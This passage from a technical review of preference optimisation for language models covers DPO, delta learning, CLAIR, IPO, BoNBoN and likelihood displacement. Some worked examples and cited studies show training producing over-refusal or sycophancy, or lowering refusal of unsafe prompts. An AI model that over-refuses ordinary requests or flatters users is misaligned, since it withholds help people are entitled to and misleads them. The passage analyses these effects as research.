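$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however poor the teachers are, as long as one is better. The rest of $v$ comes from their errors. For a student of unit length $\theta_0$ with cosine $\alpha_0$, training helps if

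$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle \theta_0^{\perp},\, v^{\perp} \rangle \;>\; 0$$

where $\perp$ marks the part of a vector at right angles to $\theta^*$. The first term is the useful signal. The second is harmful when the teachers' errors reinforce those the student already makes. In many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so if the teachers' errors are random, the second term is close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

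The theorem guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. In this example, if the student's errors are unrelated to the teachers', the average update can raise the student's accuracy to at most 80.2%, a figure the paper doesn't calculate. Training too long would lower it to 57%, because the student would end up pointing along $v$. If the teachers make their errors in the same direction, most of the error cancels in the subtraction, and the student can reach 87%. Two models from one family may well share errors like this, which would help explain why size-based pairs work. But the policy may share those errors too, a possibility the theorem excludes by assuming random teachers.

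### Olmo 3 and later tests

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes using delta learning in a full training pipeline. Its developers took completions that no longer gave the model a useful training signal and made them useful again by pairing them with much worse ones in a preference dataset called Dolci Think DPO. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used the same two generators to retrain Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and warns that such pairs can pass sycophancy to the policy even when the data seem neutral.

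The Olmo 3 developers also compared this approach with pairs labelled by a judge. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: the two kinds of data complement each other, and neither is strictly better. Olmo 3 shows that a wide gap is useful in practice, but it doesn't test whether weak chosen responses are enough, because Qwen3-32B is a strong model.

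Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a closer replication in *Decomposing the Delta*. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on 16,500 mathematics problems, with chosen solutions from the s1-7B model and rejected ones from s1-3B. They did not check the answers, yet DPO on these pairs did about as well as DPO on correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning on the s1-7B solutions alone made Nemotron-8B worse, as delta learning predicts.

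When Lee and colleagues replaced s1-7B with stronger models, mathematics scores barely changed, but science and coding scores kept rising. They also paired one model's right and wrong solutions in every combination. The policy's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, including when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. They infer that most of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. Part of the gain might also come from DPO training on mathematics regardless of the labels, which the four combinations can't rule out.

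In October 2026, Curci and colleagues reported the most serious failure so far. They kept the prompts from a judged dataset made for a small Olmo 2 model but regenerated the responses, using Qwen3-4B for the chosen ones and Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected ones. The original pairs, which came from many models, improved all six policies, by 0.5 to 3.8 points on average. The new pairs made three of the six worse and improved the others by at most 1.6 points. Four other pairs of generators also mostly did worse than the original pairs. The clearest exception used Gemma 2 27B for the chosen responses and Gemma 2 9B for the rejected ones, which improved Mistral-7B-Instruct by 0.8 points, slightly more than the original pairs did.

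They trace the problem to the habits of the two generators. Suppose the chosen model shows some irrelevant feature, such as a bulleted list, in a share $p_c$ of its responses, and the rejected model in a share $p_r$. A classifier that checks only for this feature picks the chosen response with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, it is right 75% of the time without considering quality. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. Geng and colleagues' theory allows for errors that are mostly random, but these errors are in the same direction in every batch.

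Using nine generators reduced the problem. Curci and colleagues sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark scores and always took the chosen response from the higher tier. For Gemma 2 2B, the average gain rose from 0.8 points with single pairs to 2.0, compared with 3.8 for the judged data. Two other policies also improved, but a fourth did not.

These results are hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' success on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, where preferring Qwen 2.5 3B's responses over the 1.5B model's raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0 and judged pairs raised it to 54.8. In Curci and colleagues' tests, the smaller OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.8 points from judged pairs and lost 0.1 on average from single pairs. Length may be part of the explanation. Qwen3-4B's response was longer in 82% of pairs, while Qwen 2.5 3B's responses were slightly shorter on average than the 1.5B model's. But two pairs of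 Olmo 2 generators produced responses of almost equal length and still did badly. Curci and colleagues also didn't test Geng and colleagues' exact pair, and they used a length-normalised version of DPO.

Two models from the same family don't always differ in a useful way either. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* paired responses from the 7B and 3B versions of ZeroSearch, a model trained for search. Training Qwen3-8B on these pairs lowered its F1 score on MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark, by 1.3 points. The paper suggests that the two versions had trained on tasks of different difficulty and so differed in more than strength.

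### CLAIR: editing one response

Editing one response to make the other can keep most irrelevant differences out of the pair. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions). The policy writes a response, and a stronger model revises it to be clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one.

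In one example, a user asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Llama-3-8B-Instruct first counted two Parisian restaurants and later three. GPT-4-turbo corrected the count and kept the outline of the answer, but it also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, so even this edit wasn't quite minimal.

CLAIR's chosen responses are usually better than anything the policy would write, while delta learning's may be worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that the loss should differ accordingly. DPO depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards $r_w$ of the chosen response and $r_l$ of the rejected one. Rewards of 1 and 0 give the same loss as rewards of −1 and −2, although the chosen response has become more likely in the first case and less likely in the second. Their Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) has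 two versions that specify the direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits pairs whose chosen response is better than the policy's own. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's more, which suits pairs whose chosen response is worse than the policy's own. If the chosen response has a reward of 1 and the rejected one a reward of 0, the loss is −0.23 under APO-zero and 0 under APO-down. If the rewards are −1 and −2, the losses are −0.15 and −0.46. The first outcome therefore has the lower loss under APO-zero, and the second has the lower loss under APO-down.

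D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained the policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on each. GPT-4-turbo made the revisions and judged the policy's own pairs. The table gives the change in points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers, where the policy scored 41.45 before this training. Overlap is the share of tokens the two responses have in common.

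| Chosen and rejected responses | Overlap | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | Fine-tuning on chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over the policy's response (CLAIR) | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 | +0.65 |
| Two from the policy, judged | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 | +0.65 |
| Two from other models, judged | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 | −1.95 |
| New GPT-4-turbo response over the policy's | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 | +2.45 |

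CLAIR did best, but only with APO-zero. With DPO, CLAIR improved the policy by about half a point, far less than judged pairs of the policy's own responses did.

The last row of the table pairs responses from two unequal models. The gap is wide and the labels should nearly always be right, yet every preference loss tested made the policy worse, and only fine-tuning improved it. Revising the response kept the stronger model's help but removed many of the incidental differences, which is good evidence that those differences caused the damage.

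The table inflates every method's result because it reports the best of 18 checkpoints, selected on the test itself. Averaged over all checkpoints, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.9 points, while the policy's own judged pairs gained 1.6 with APO-down, the loss function that worked best for them on that measure. On AlpacaEval 2, the judged pairs did better than CLAIR, 7.6 points to 5.1. CLAIR's advantage over ordinary judged pairs is therefore modest and depends on the benchmark.

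The argument for matching the loss to the data has better support. About 80% of the chosen responses from other models came from generators weaker than the policy, and APO-down worked best on that data, as predicted. By the same reasoning, APO-zero is worth trying on Geng and colleagues' failed 72B pairs, where DPO lowered the probability of responses better than the policy's own. They used only DPO and SimPO, so APO-zero is untested on those pairs.

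### Gap or quality?

Geng and colleagues found that chosen responses no better than the policy's own were enough to improve it, while Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters most in DPO. Both groups trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the choice of policy can't explain why their findings differ.

Pan and colleagues varied one response in the pair while holding the other fixed, whereas Geng and colleagues varied both at once by pairing models of different sizes. To measure the effect of the chosen response's quality, they took the best result for each model that supplied chosen responses, regardless of which model supplied the rejected ones.

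Even Pan and colleagues' weakest pairs improved the policy's win rate, and Geng and colleagues got smaller gains when the model that wrote the chosen responses was much weaker than the policy. In both studies, widening an already large gap between chosen and rejected responses added little.

Geng and colleagues found almost no further gain from raising chosen responses above the policy's own level, while Pan and colleagues found a clear gain from better chosen responses even at a similar margin. The two findings would be compatible if Pan and colleagues' weaker chosen responses were mostly worse than what the policy writes, which would be easy to check by scoring the policy's own responses with the same reward model. Picking the best response to each prompt with a reward model may also add information that using a larger generator doesn't, since the larger generator is better only on average.

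Lee and colleagues' results don't separate the effect of the chosen responses' quality from the effect of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. They improved the model that wrote the chosen responses and kept the one that wrote the rejected responses fixed, so quality and gap increased together. A direct test would use the same generators throughout and hold the gap constant while moving the chosen responses from below the policy's level to above it.

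Until someone runs that test, a team that can get better responses than its policy produces has good reason to use them as chosen responses. Delta learning is most useful to a team that can't, for instance because its policy is already the strongest model it can use. Curci and colleagues' results suggest that such a team should draw its pairs from several generators and compare the trained policy with the original before relying on the size rule.

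## The reward that a set of pairs defines

Benchmark scores show how well a policy does after training on a set of pairs, but not what the pairs taught it. Under one assumption there is a formula for that. Suppose that, for a given prompt, chosen responses follow a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected responses a distribution $\pi_l$, and that every pair combines two independent draws. Pan and colleagues proved in 2025 that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is then

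$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In RLHF, the best policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Comparing this policy with the one learned from the pairs shows that the pairs define the reward $r(y) = \log\big(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y)\big)$, up to an additive constant.

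### Where the ratio comes from

Take any two responses $a$ and $b$. A pair with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected occurs with probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse pair with probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. For these pairs, the DPO loss is lowest when the gap in implicit reward equals the log odds that $a$ is the chosen one:

$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(b) = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

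Scoring each response by $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ satisfies this condition for all pairs at once. Since $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, solving for $\pi$ gives the theorem. A reward model trained on the same pairs has the same optimal scores.

The theorem assumes nothing about human preferences, but it requires the chosen and rejected responses to be independent, which holds when two prompts or two models write them separately. CLAIR's pairs violate this assumption because an edited response depends on the original. A judge's pairs also violate it, because whether a response is chosen depends on the response it is compared with. For example, suppose a prompt has two equally common responses with a true reward gap of 3, and a developer labels random pairs of samples by the Bradley-Terry formula. At $\beta = 1$, DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of the better response by about 20.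 Putting the overall frequencies of chosen and rejected responses into the theorem gives a factor of only 7.

Pan and colleagues argue that the chosen responses limit DPO, using an example with $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses from the reference model, where the optimum is exactly $\pi_w$. Developers normally use a smaller $\beta$, which makes the optimum overshoot $\pi_w$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is twice as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones gains a factor of $2^{10}$, about 1,000. Conversely, *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives the rejected distribution that leads to a given target policy when the chosen responses come from the reference model. By that formula, doubling a response's odds at $\beta = 0.1$ only requires it to be about 7% rarer, relative to other responses, among the rejected responses.

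The overshoot disappears if the rejected responses come from the current policy, as in Pan and colleagues' online experiment. Setting $\pi_l = \pi$ in the theorem and solving gives $\pi \propto \pi_w^{1/(1+\beta)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is nearly the chosen distribution. This fits their finding that online DPO did little better than fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

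### Opposed prompts

RLCD samples its two responses independently, so the theorem applies directly:

$$r(y) = \log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x_+)}{\pi_0(y \mid x_-)}$$

Each prompt produces half the responses in the data, so by Bayes' rule this reward is the log odds that a response came from the positive prompt rather than the negative one. Anything that helps to tell the two prompts' outputs apart therefore earns a reward, whether or not it makes a response better. DLMA's score for a pair is the difference between two such rewards.

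Suppose a user asks a question that touches on something dangerous, and the model has three possible replies:

| Reply | Reference model | Positive prompt | Negative prompt | Reward | After DPO, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, safe answer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 29% |
| Apologetic refusal | 30% | 40% | 10% | +1.39 | 69% |
| Harmful answer | 20% | 10% | 40% | −1.39 | 3% |

The harmful answer nearly disappears, as intended. But the policy now refuses 69% of the time, while the positive prompt produces a refusal only 40% of the time, which is the rate context distillation would have reached. The plain answer becomes less common because it is equally likely under both prompts, so its reward is zero. In the data, the refusal is preferred to the plain answer in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of pairs, and the reverse is true in only 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%.

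At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives the plain answer about once in 630,000 replies.

Checking the labels might not reveal a problem. If the plain answer is best and the harmful one worst, 61% of the pairs with two different replies have the right label, which is higher than RLCD's measured accuracy on harmlessness in 2023.

The example also shows why Yang and colleagues wanted the two prompts to look alike. Suppose both prompts produced refusals 30% of the time, while the positive prompt produced plain answers 60% of the time and the negative prompt 30%. The reward for refusing would be zero, and the policy at $\beta = 1$ would give the plain answer 74% of the time and refuse 22%.

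### Best and worst from separate pools

For best-versus-worst selection, let $F(y)$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score below $y$. A response is the best of $N$ samples only if the other $N - 1$ all score lower, so the best response has the distribution $N F^{N-1}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, ignoring ties. The worst has $N(1-F)^{N-1}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If the two come from separate pools, they are independent, and

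$$\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)} = \left(\frac{F(y)}{1 - F(y)}\right)^{N-1}$$

The reward is $N - 1$ times the log odds of the percentile. With pools of five, a median response gets a reward of 0, one at the 90th percentile gets 8.8 and one at the 99th gets 18.4. The factor $N - 1$ is why the reward gap in Pukdee and colleagues' analysis grows in proportion to $N$. The judge's scores affect the reward only through the ranking, so at a given percentile, a response that is slightly better than the rest gets the same reward as one that is far better.

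This reward is too steep for DPO's usual settings. If scores vary continuously, the policy's weights have a finite sum only when $\beta$ is greater than $N - 1$, so a pool of five requires $\beta$ above 4. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum puts almost all of its probability on the highest-scoring responses.

### Labels that never reverse

In practice, developers take the best and worst responses from the same pool, so the two draws aren't independent. With separate pools, the best response in a weak pool is sometimes chosen over a better response that was the worst in a strong pool. Within one pool, if a judge scores $a$ above $b$, then $a$ can be chosen over $b$ but $b$ is never chosen over $a$.

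*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) gives the optimal odds between any two responses as the reference model's odds multiplied by the preference odds to the power $1/\beta$. If response $a$ always beats response $b$, its preference odds are infinite, so its optimal odds are infinite for every $\beta$. No finite log-odds then minimizes the DPO loss, because raising the log-odds of $a$ over $b$ always lowers the loss.

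In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this weakness with three responses. The first always beat the other two, and the second always beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on the first response at every $\beta$ they tried.

Small samples cause the same problem even when the true preference is uncertain. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, three independent labels will be unanimous about 52% of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. More data helps with opposed prompts, because similar responses appear as both preferred and rejected, but it doesn't help with pairs from single pools, since the judge's ranking stays the same.

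According to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), the loss approaches its lowest value when the rejected responses lose all their probability and every chosen response keeps some. In an example from *Rethinking DPO* (2025), a policy that assigns 0.1 to the chosen response and 0 to the rejected one already minimises the loss, and the remaining 0.9 can go to any other responses. By contrast, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that if labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so that any response can win, the optimum keeps some probability on every response in the data that the reference model can produce.

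When the loss has no minimum at a finite reward gap, the result depends on when training stops. Once the loss is small, cutting it by another factor of ten widens the implicit reward gap by about 2.3. At $\beta = 0.1$, that multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by ten billion. The learning rate and the number of passes through the data therefore largely determine how far the model moves from the reference model, which $\beta$ is supposed to control.

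The ideal scores for West-of-N's reward model are also infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this matters less in RLHF, because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. The KL penalty can then counterbalance the reward.

### IPO: a fixed target for every pair

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Let $h$ be the change in the log odds of the chosen response against the rejected one, relative to the reference model. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

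$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right], \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, so the odds should grow by a factor of about 148, and any further growth raises the loss. If two responses start out equally likely and one always wins, the winner's probability ends up at 62% for $\beta = 1$, 73% for $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.3% for $\beta = 0.1$. DPO would raise it to 100% for all three values of $\beta$.

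IPO makes the reward less extreme without changing how it ranks responses. When the chosen and rejected responses come independently from opposed prompts, minimising the squared loss gives a reward proportional to the probability that a response came from the positive prompt, rather than to the log odds. This extends the published analysis, which assumes that both responses come from one distribution. In the example with three replies, a policy trained with IPO at $\beta = 0.1$ would still give the plain answer 12% of the time, but it would refuse 88% of the time.

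According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), the single target also pushes too hard on pairs that are nearly tied and too weakly on pairs with a clear winner.

IPO's result also depends on which responses the developer samples. When both responses come from the same distribution, IPO rewards a response for its chance of beating a random draw from that distribution. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. If all three are equally common, B wins 63% of its comparisons and A wins 57%, so IPO favours B even though A usually beats it. If 80% of samples are B and the rest are split evenly, A wins 59% and B wins 54%, so IPO favours A. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed sampling distribution avoids such reversals for all possible preferences. It also proves that IPO always gets the order right when preferences grow stronger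 with distance in the ranking, as they do under Bradley-Terry. Even then, sampling more of the better responses can make the policy's output less varied.

### BoNBoN: a target from the pool size

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) replaces the free choice of $\beta$ with a target derived from the pool size. Gui and colleagues want a policy whose single answer is as good as the best of $n$ samples from the reference model. For $n = 8$, best-of-$n$ sampling beats an ordinary sample 89% of the time, at a KL divergence from the reference model of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.2. They show that no policy with the same divergence could win as much as one percentage point more often.

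Under the best-of-$n$ distribution, the log ratio to the reference model is $\log n + (n-1)\log F$. The average of $\log F$ is $-1/n$ for the best response in a pool and $-(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n)$ for the worst. Subtracting gives the average amount by which the log odds of best against worst should rise:

$$(n-1)\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

Gui and colleagues use this number as the IPO target. It is 1 for $n = 2$, 8.3 for $n = 5$ and 18.2 for $n = 8$, which correspond to $\beta$ values of 0.5, 0.06 and 0.028. The calculation needs only the two averages, so it works even when the best and worst responses come from the same pool.

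The best-of-$n$ policy, which they describe as the minimiser of this loss, only approximately minimises it, because the loss applies an average target to every pair. The discrepancy is small for $n = 2$. The minimiser in that case is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{2F}$ up to a constant, and it beats the reference model 65.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2.

IPO and DPO share a more serious weakness. Training can lower the probability of both responses, as long as the rejected one's falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. Their full method, BoNBoN, therefore adds a fine-tuning term that directly raises the probability of the best response, with a weight of 0.005 so that the two terms contribute about equally.

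BoNBoN was tested on Pythia-2.8B, a small model even by 2024 standards, using Anthropic's conversations and Reddit summaries. At similar win rates, BoNBoN kept responses close to their original length, while some DPO and IPO policies nearly doubled it. Fine-tuning on the best responses alone achieved little. The same reward model was used to select the responses and determine the wins, so the results show how well each policy learned that model's ranking, which may differ from people's.

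### Responses missing from the data

Pan and colleagues also prove that a DPO training step leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the response never appears in the data. They conclude that DPO can't promote good responses that the dataset lacks.

Their proof assumes that training can adjust the log ratio of each response without affecting the others, but probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the only pairs in the earlier example prefer the refusal to the harmful answer. If training raises the refusal's unnormalised log probability by 1 and lowers the harmful answer's by 1, the plain answer falls from 50% to 36%, even though it appears in none of the pairs.

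The proof also ignores shared parameters, which matter more. A language model uses the same weights for every response, so an update on one response also changes the probability of similar ones. Otherwise DPO would have no effect on prompts outside the training set. In Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings, responses with dozens of headings became much more likely even though the data contained none.

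The ratio theorem has a similar limitation. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) derives the match between rewards and optimal policies for tabular policies, which have a separate parameter for every response. A real network may not be able to represent the policy in the formula. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies the key question as how closely DPO can approximate the true preference log odds.

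Bad responses can also become more likely when the data lack them. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) constructs a case with three responses, only two of which the reference model produces. A policy can fit the DPO objective closely on those two and still perform arbitrarily badly because of the third. Pan and colleagues are right that the loss contains no direct signal in favour of a good response that is missing from the data. Whether such a response becomes more likely depends on what it has in common with the responses that training makes more or less likely.

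## How training changes the probability of each response

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose both responses in a pair start with a log probability of −60, and training with $\beta = 0.1$ lowers the chosen one to −65 and the rejected one to −85. The implicit rewards are now −0.5 and −2.5, and the pair's loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13. But the policy is about 150 times less likely to produce the chosen response than before. The loss would be the same if the log probabilities had moved to −50 and −70.

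The lost probability has to go to other responses, which are sometimes worse than either response in the pair. Reward models don't have this problem because their scores don't have to add up to one.

### The DPO gradient

For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$$

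The weight $w$ starts at 0.5 for every pair and shrinks as the reward gap grows. In the example above, it ends at 0.12.

Each step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, but both pushes act on the same parameters. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log probabilities. A small step on one pair, with learning rate $\eta$, changes them by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) = \eta\beta w\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) = \eta\beta w\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

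The gap between the two responses' log probabilities grows by $\eta\beta w\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. The chosen response still becomes less likely whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the chosen response's log probability falls by $0.6\,\eta\beta w$ and the rejected one's by $2.4\,\eta\beta w$.

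Preference training can make the chosen response either more or less likely. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm and found that both responses became less likely. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses became more likely. They attribute the increase to the greater difference between UltraFeedback's responses, which often come from models of unequal strength, although Mistral-7B is also five times larger than Pythia-1.4B. In a toy problem, the chosen responses became more likely when there were few prompts and less likely when there were many. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found that preference training also made both responses less likely on programming tasks, whereas supervised fine-tuning left the chosen response about as likely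 as before.

Fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues did in 2023 to bring the reference model closer to the data, can also contribute. If the reference model then matches the distribution of chosen responses exactly, the average log ratio over those responses is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big] \le 0$$

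Any change to the policy then makes the chosen responses less likely on average. *MaPPO* (2025) credits this argument to a 2024 follow-up by Rafailov and colleagues. Tajwar and colleagues object that the match is not exact in ordinary pipelines. However, Ren and Sutherland found in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024) that fine-tuning for longer before DPO made this drop in likelihood worse.

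### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability. They consider it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiment, a model reads a statement and gives a one-token answer saying whether it agrees. They fine-tuned three models on the chosen tokens and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

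| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Variants of "no" and of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Variants of "yes" |
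| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the preferred and rejected tokens were opposites, the probability went to the preferred answer written with different capitalization or an extra space. When they were close in meaning, some of it went to the opposite answer. IPO gave similar results, so setting a fixed target for the gap between the two responses doesn't prevent displacement. Earlier work had blamed limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the initial fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues found displacement even when they trained on a single prompt with one-token responses, and in models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning.

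One explanation starts from how a model scores the next token. The model turns the text so far into a vector, called the hidden embedding, and takes its inner product with a fixed-length vector for each token in the vocabulary. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token.

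Here is an invented example with two coordinates, one for negation and one for emphasis. Let "No" be (2, 0), "Never" (2, 1) and "Yes" (−2, −1). Training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction (0, −1). A step of length 1 leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If "No", "Yes" and "Never" started at 60%, 30% and 10%, they end at about 41%, 56% and 3%. The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 6 to 16, as the loss requires, but the model now usually answers "Yes". (The example ignores changes to the token vectors themselves, which would help "No" somewhat.)

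### Predicting which pairs cause it

For responses of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a measure they call the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

The score takes the condition from the DPO gradient and replaces the gradients with hidden embeddings. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the data, with no training.

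To test the score, they sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate policy on each group. The higher a group's CHES scores, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell. In the lowest-scoring group, that probability rose.

CHES also depends on the lengths of the two responses. With Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings on UltraFeedback were positive. If they all had about the same value $c$, the score would be roughly $c\,|y_w|\,(|y_l| - |y_w|)$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This score would be positive whenever the rejected response was longer. Filtering by the plain score would therefore favour pairs with long chosen responses, so Razin and colleagues divide by length before filtering.

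Their most worrying result is that training models solely to refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from the model itself, and a judge marked refusals as better than compliant answers. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts.

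Both models already refused often, so over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another resembles training it to prefer "No" over "Never". Training separately on pairs of compliant answers caused the same drop.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Training on all the data with a fine-tuning term for the chosen response added to the DPO loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did. The filter mostly removes pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply, so a developer could probably get much of the benefit by requiring each pair to have one refusal and one compliant answer, though Razin and colleagues don't test this.

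They also don't claim that displacement is usually harmful. DPO has improved many models, which suggests that in ordinary instruction following the probability mostly moves to acceptable responses.

### Small edits and DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues had reported falling probabilities for chosen responses earlier in 2024, in a paper on a model called Smaug, and linked them to pairs with a small edit distance, in which few tokens differ. Such pairs are prone to this problem because the DPO gradient's downward push on the rejected response cancels much of its upward push on the chosen one. The cancellation is complete over a shared opening, where the two responses have identical gradients. After the first difference, much of the push still cancels because many tokens are the same and their contexts are similar.

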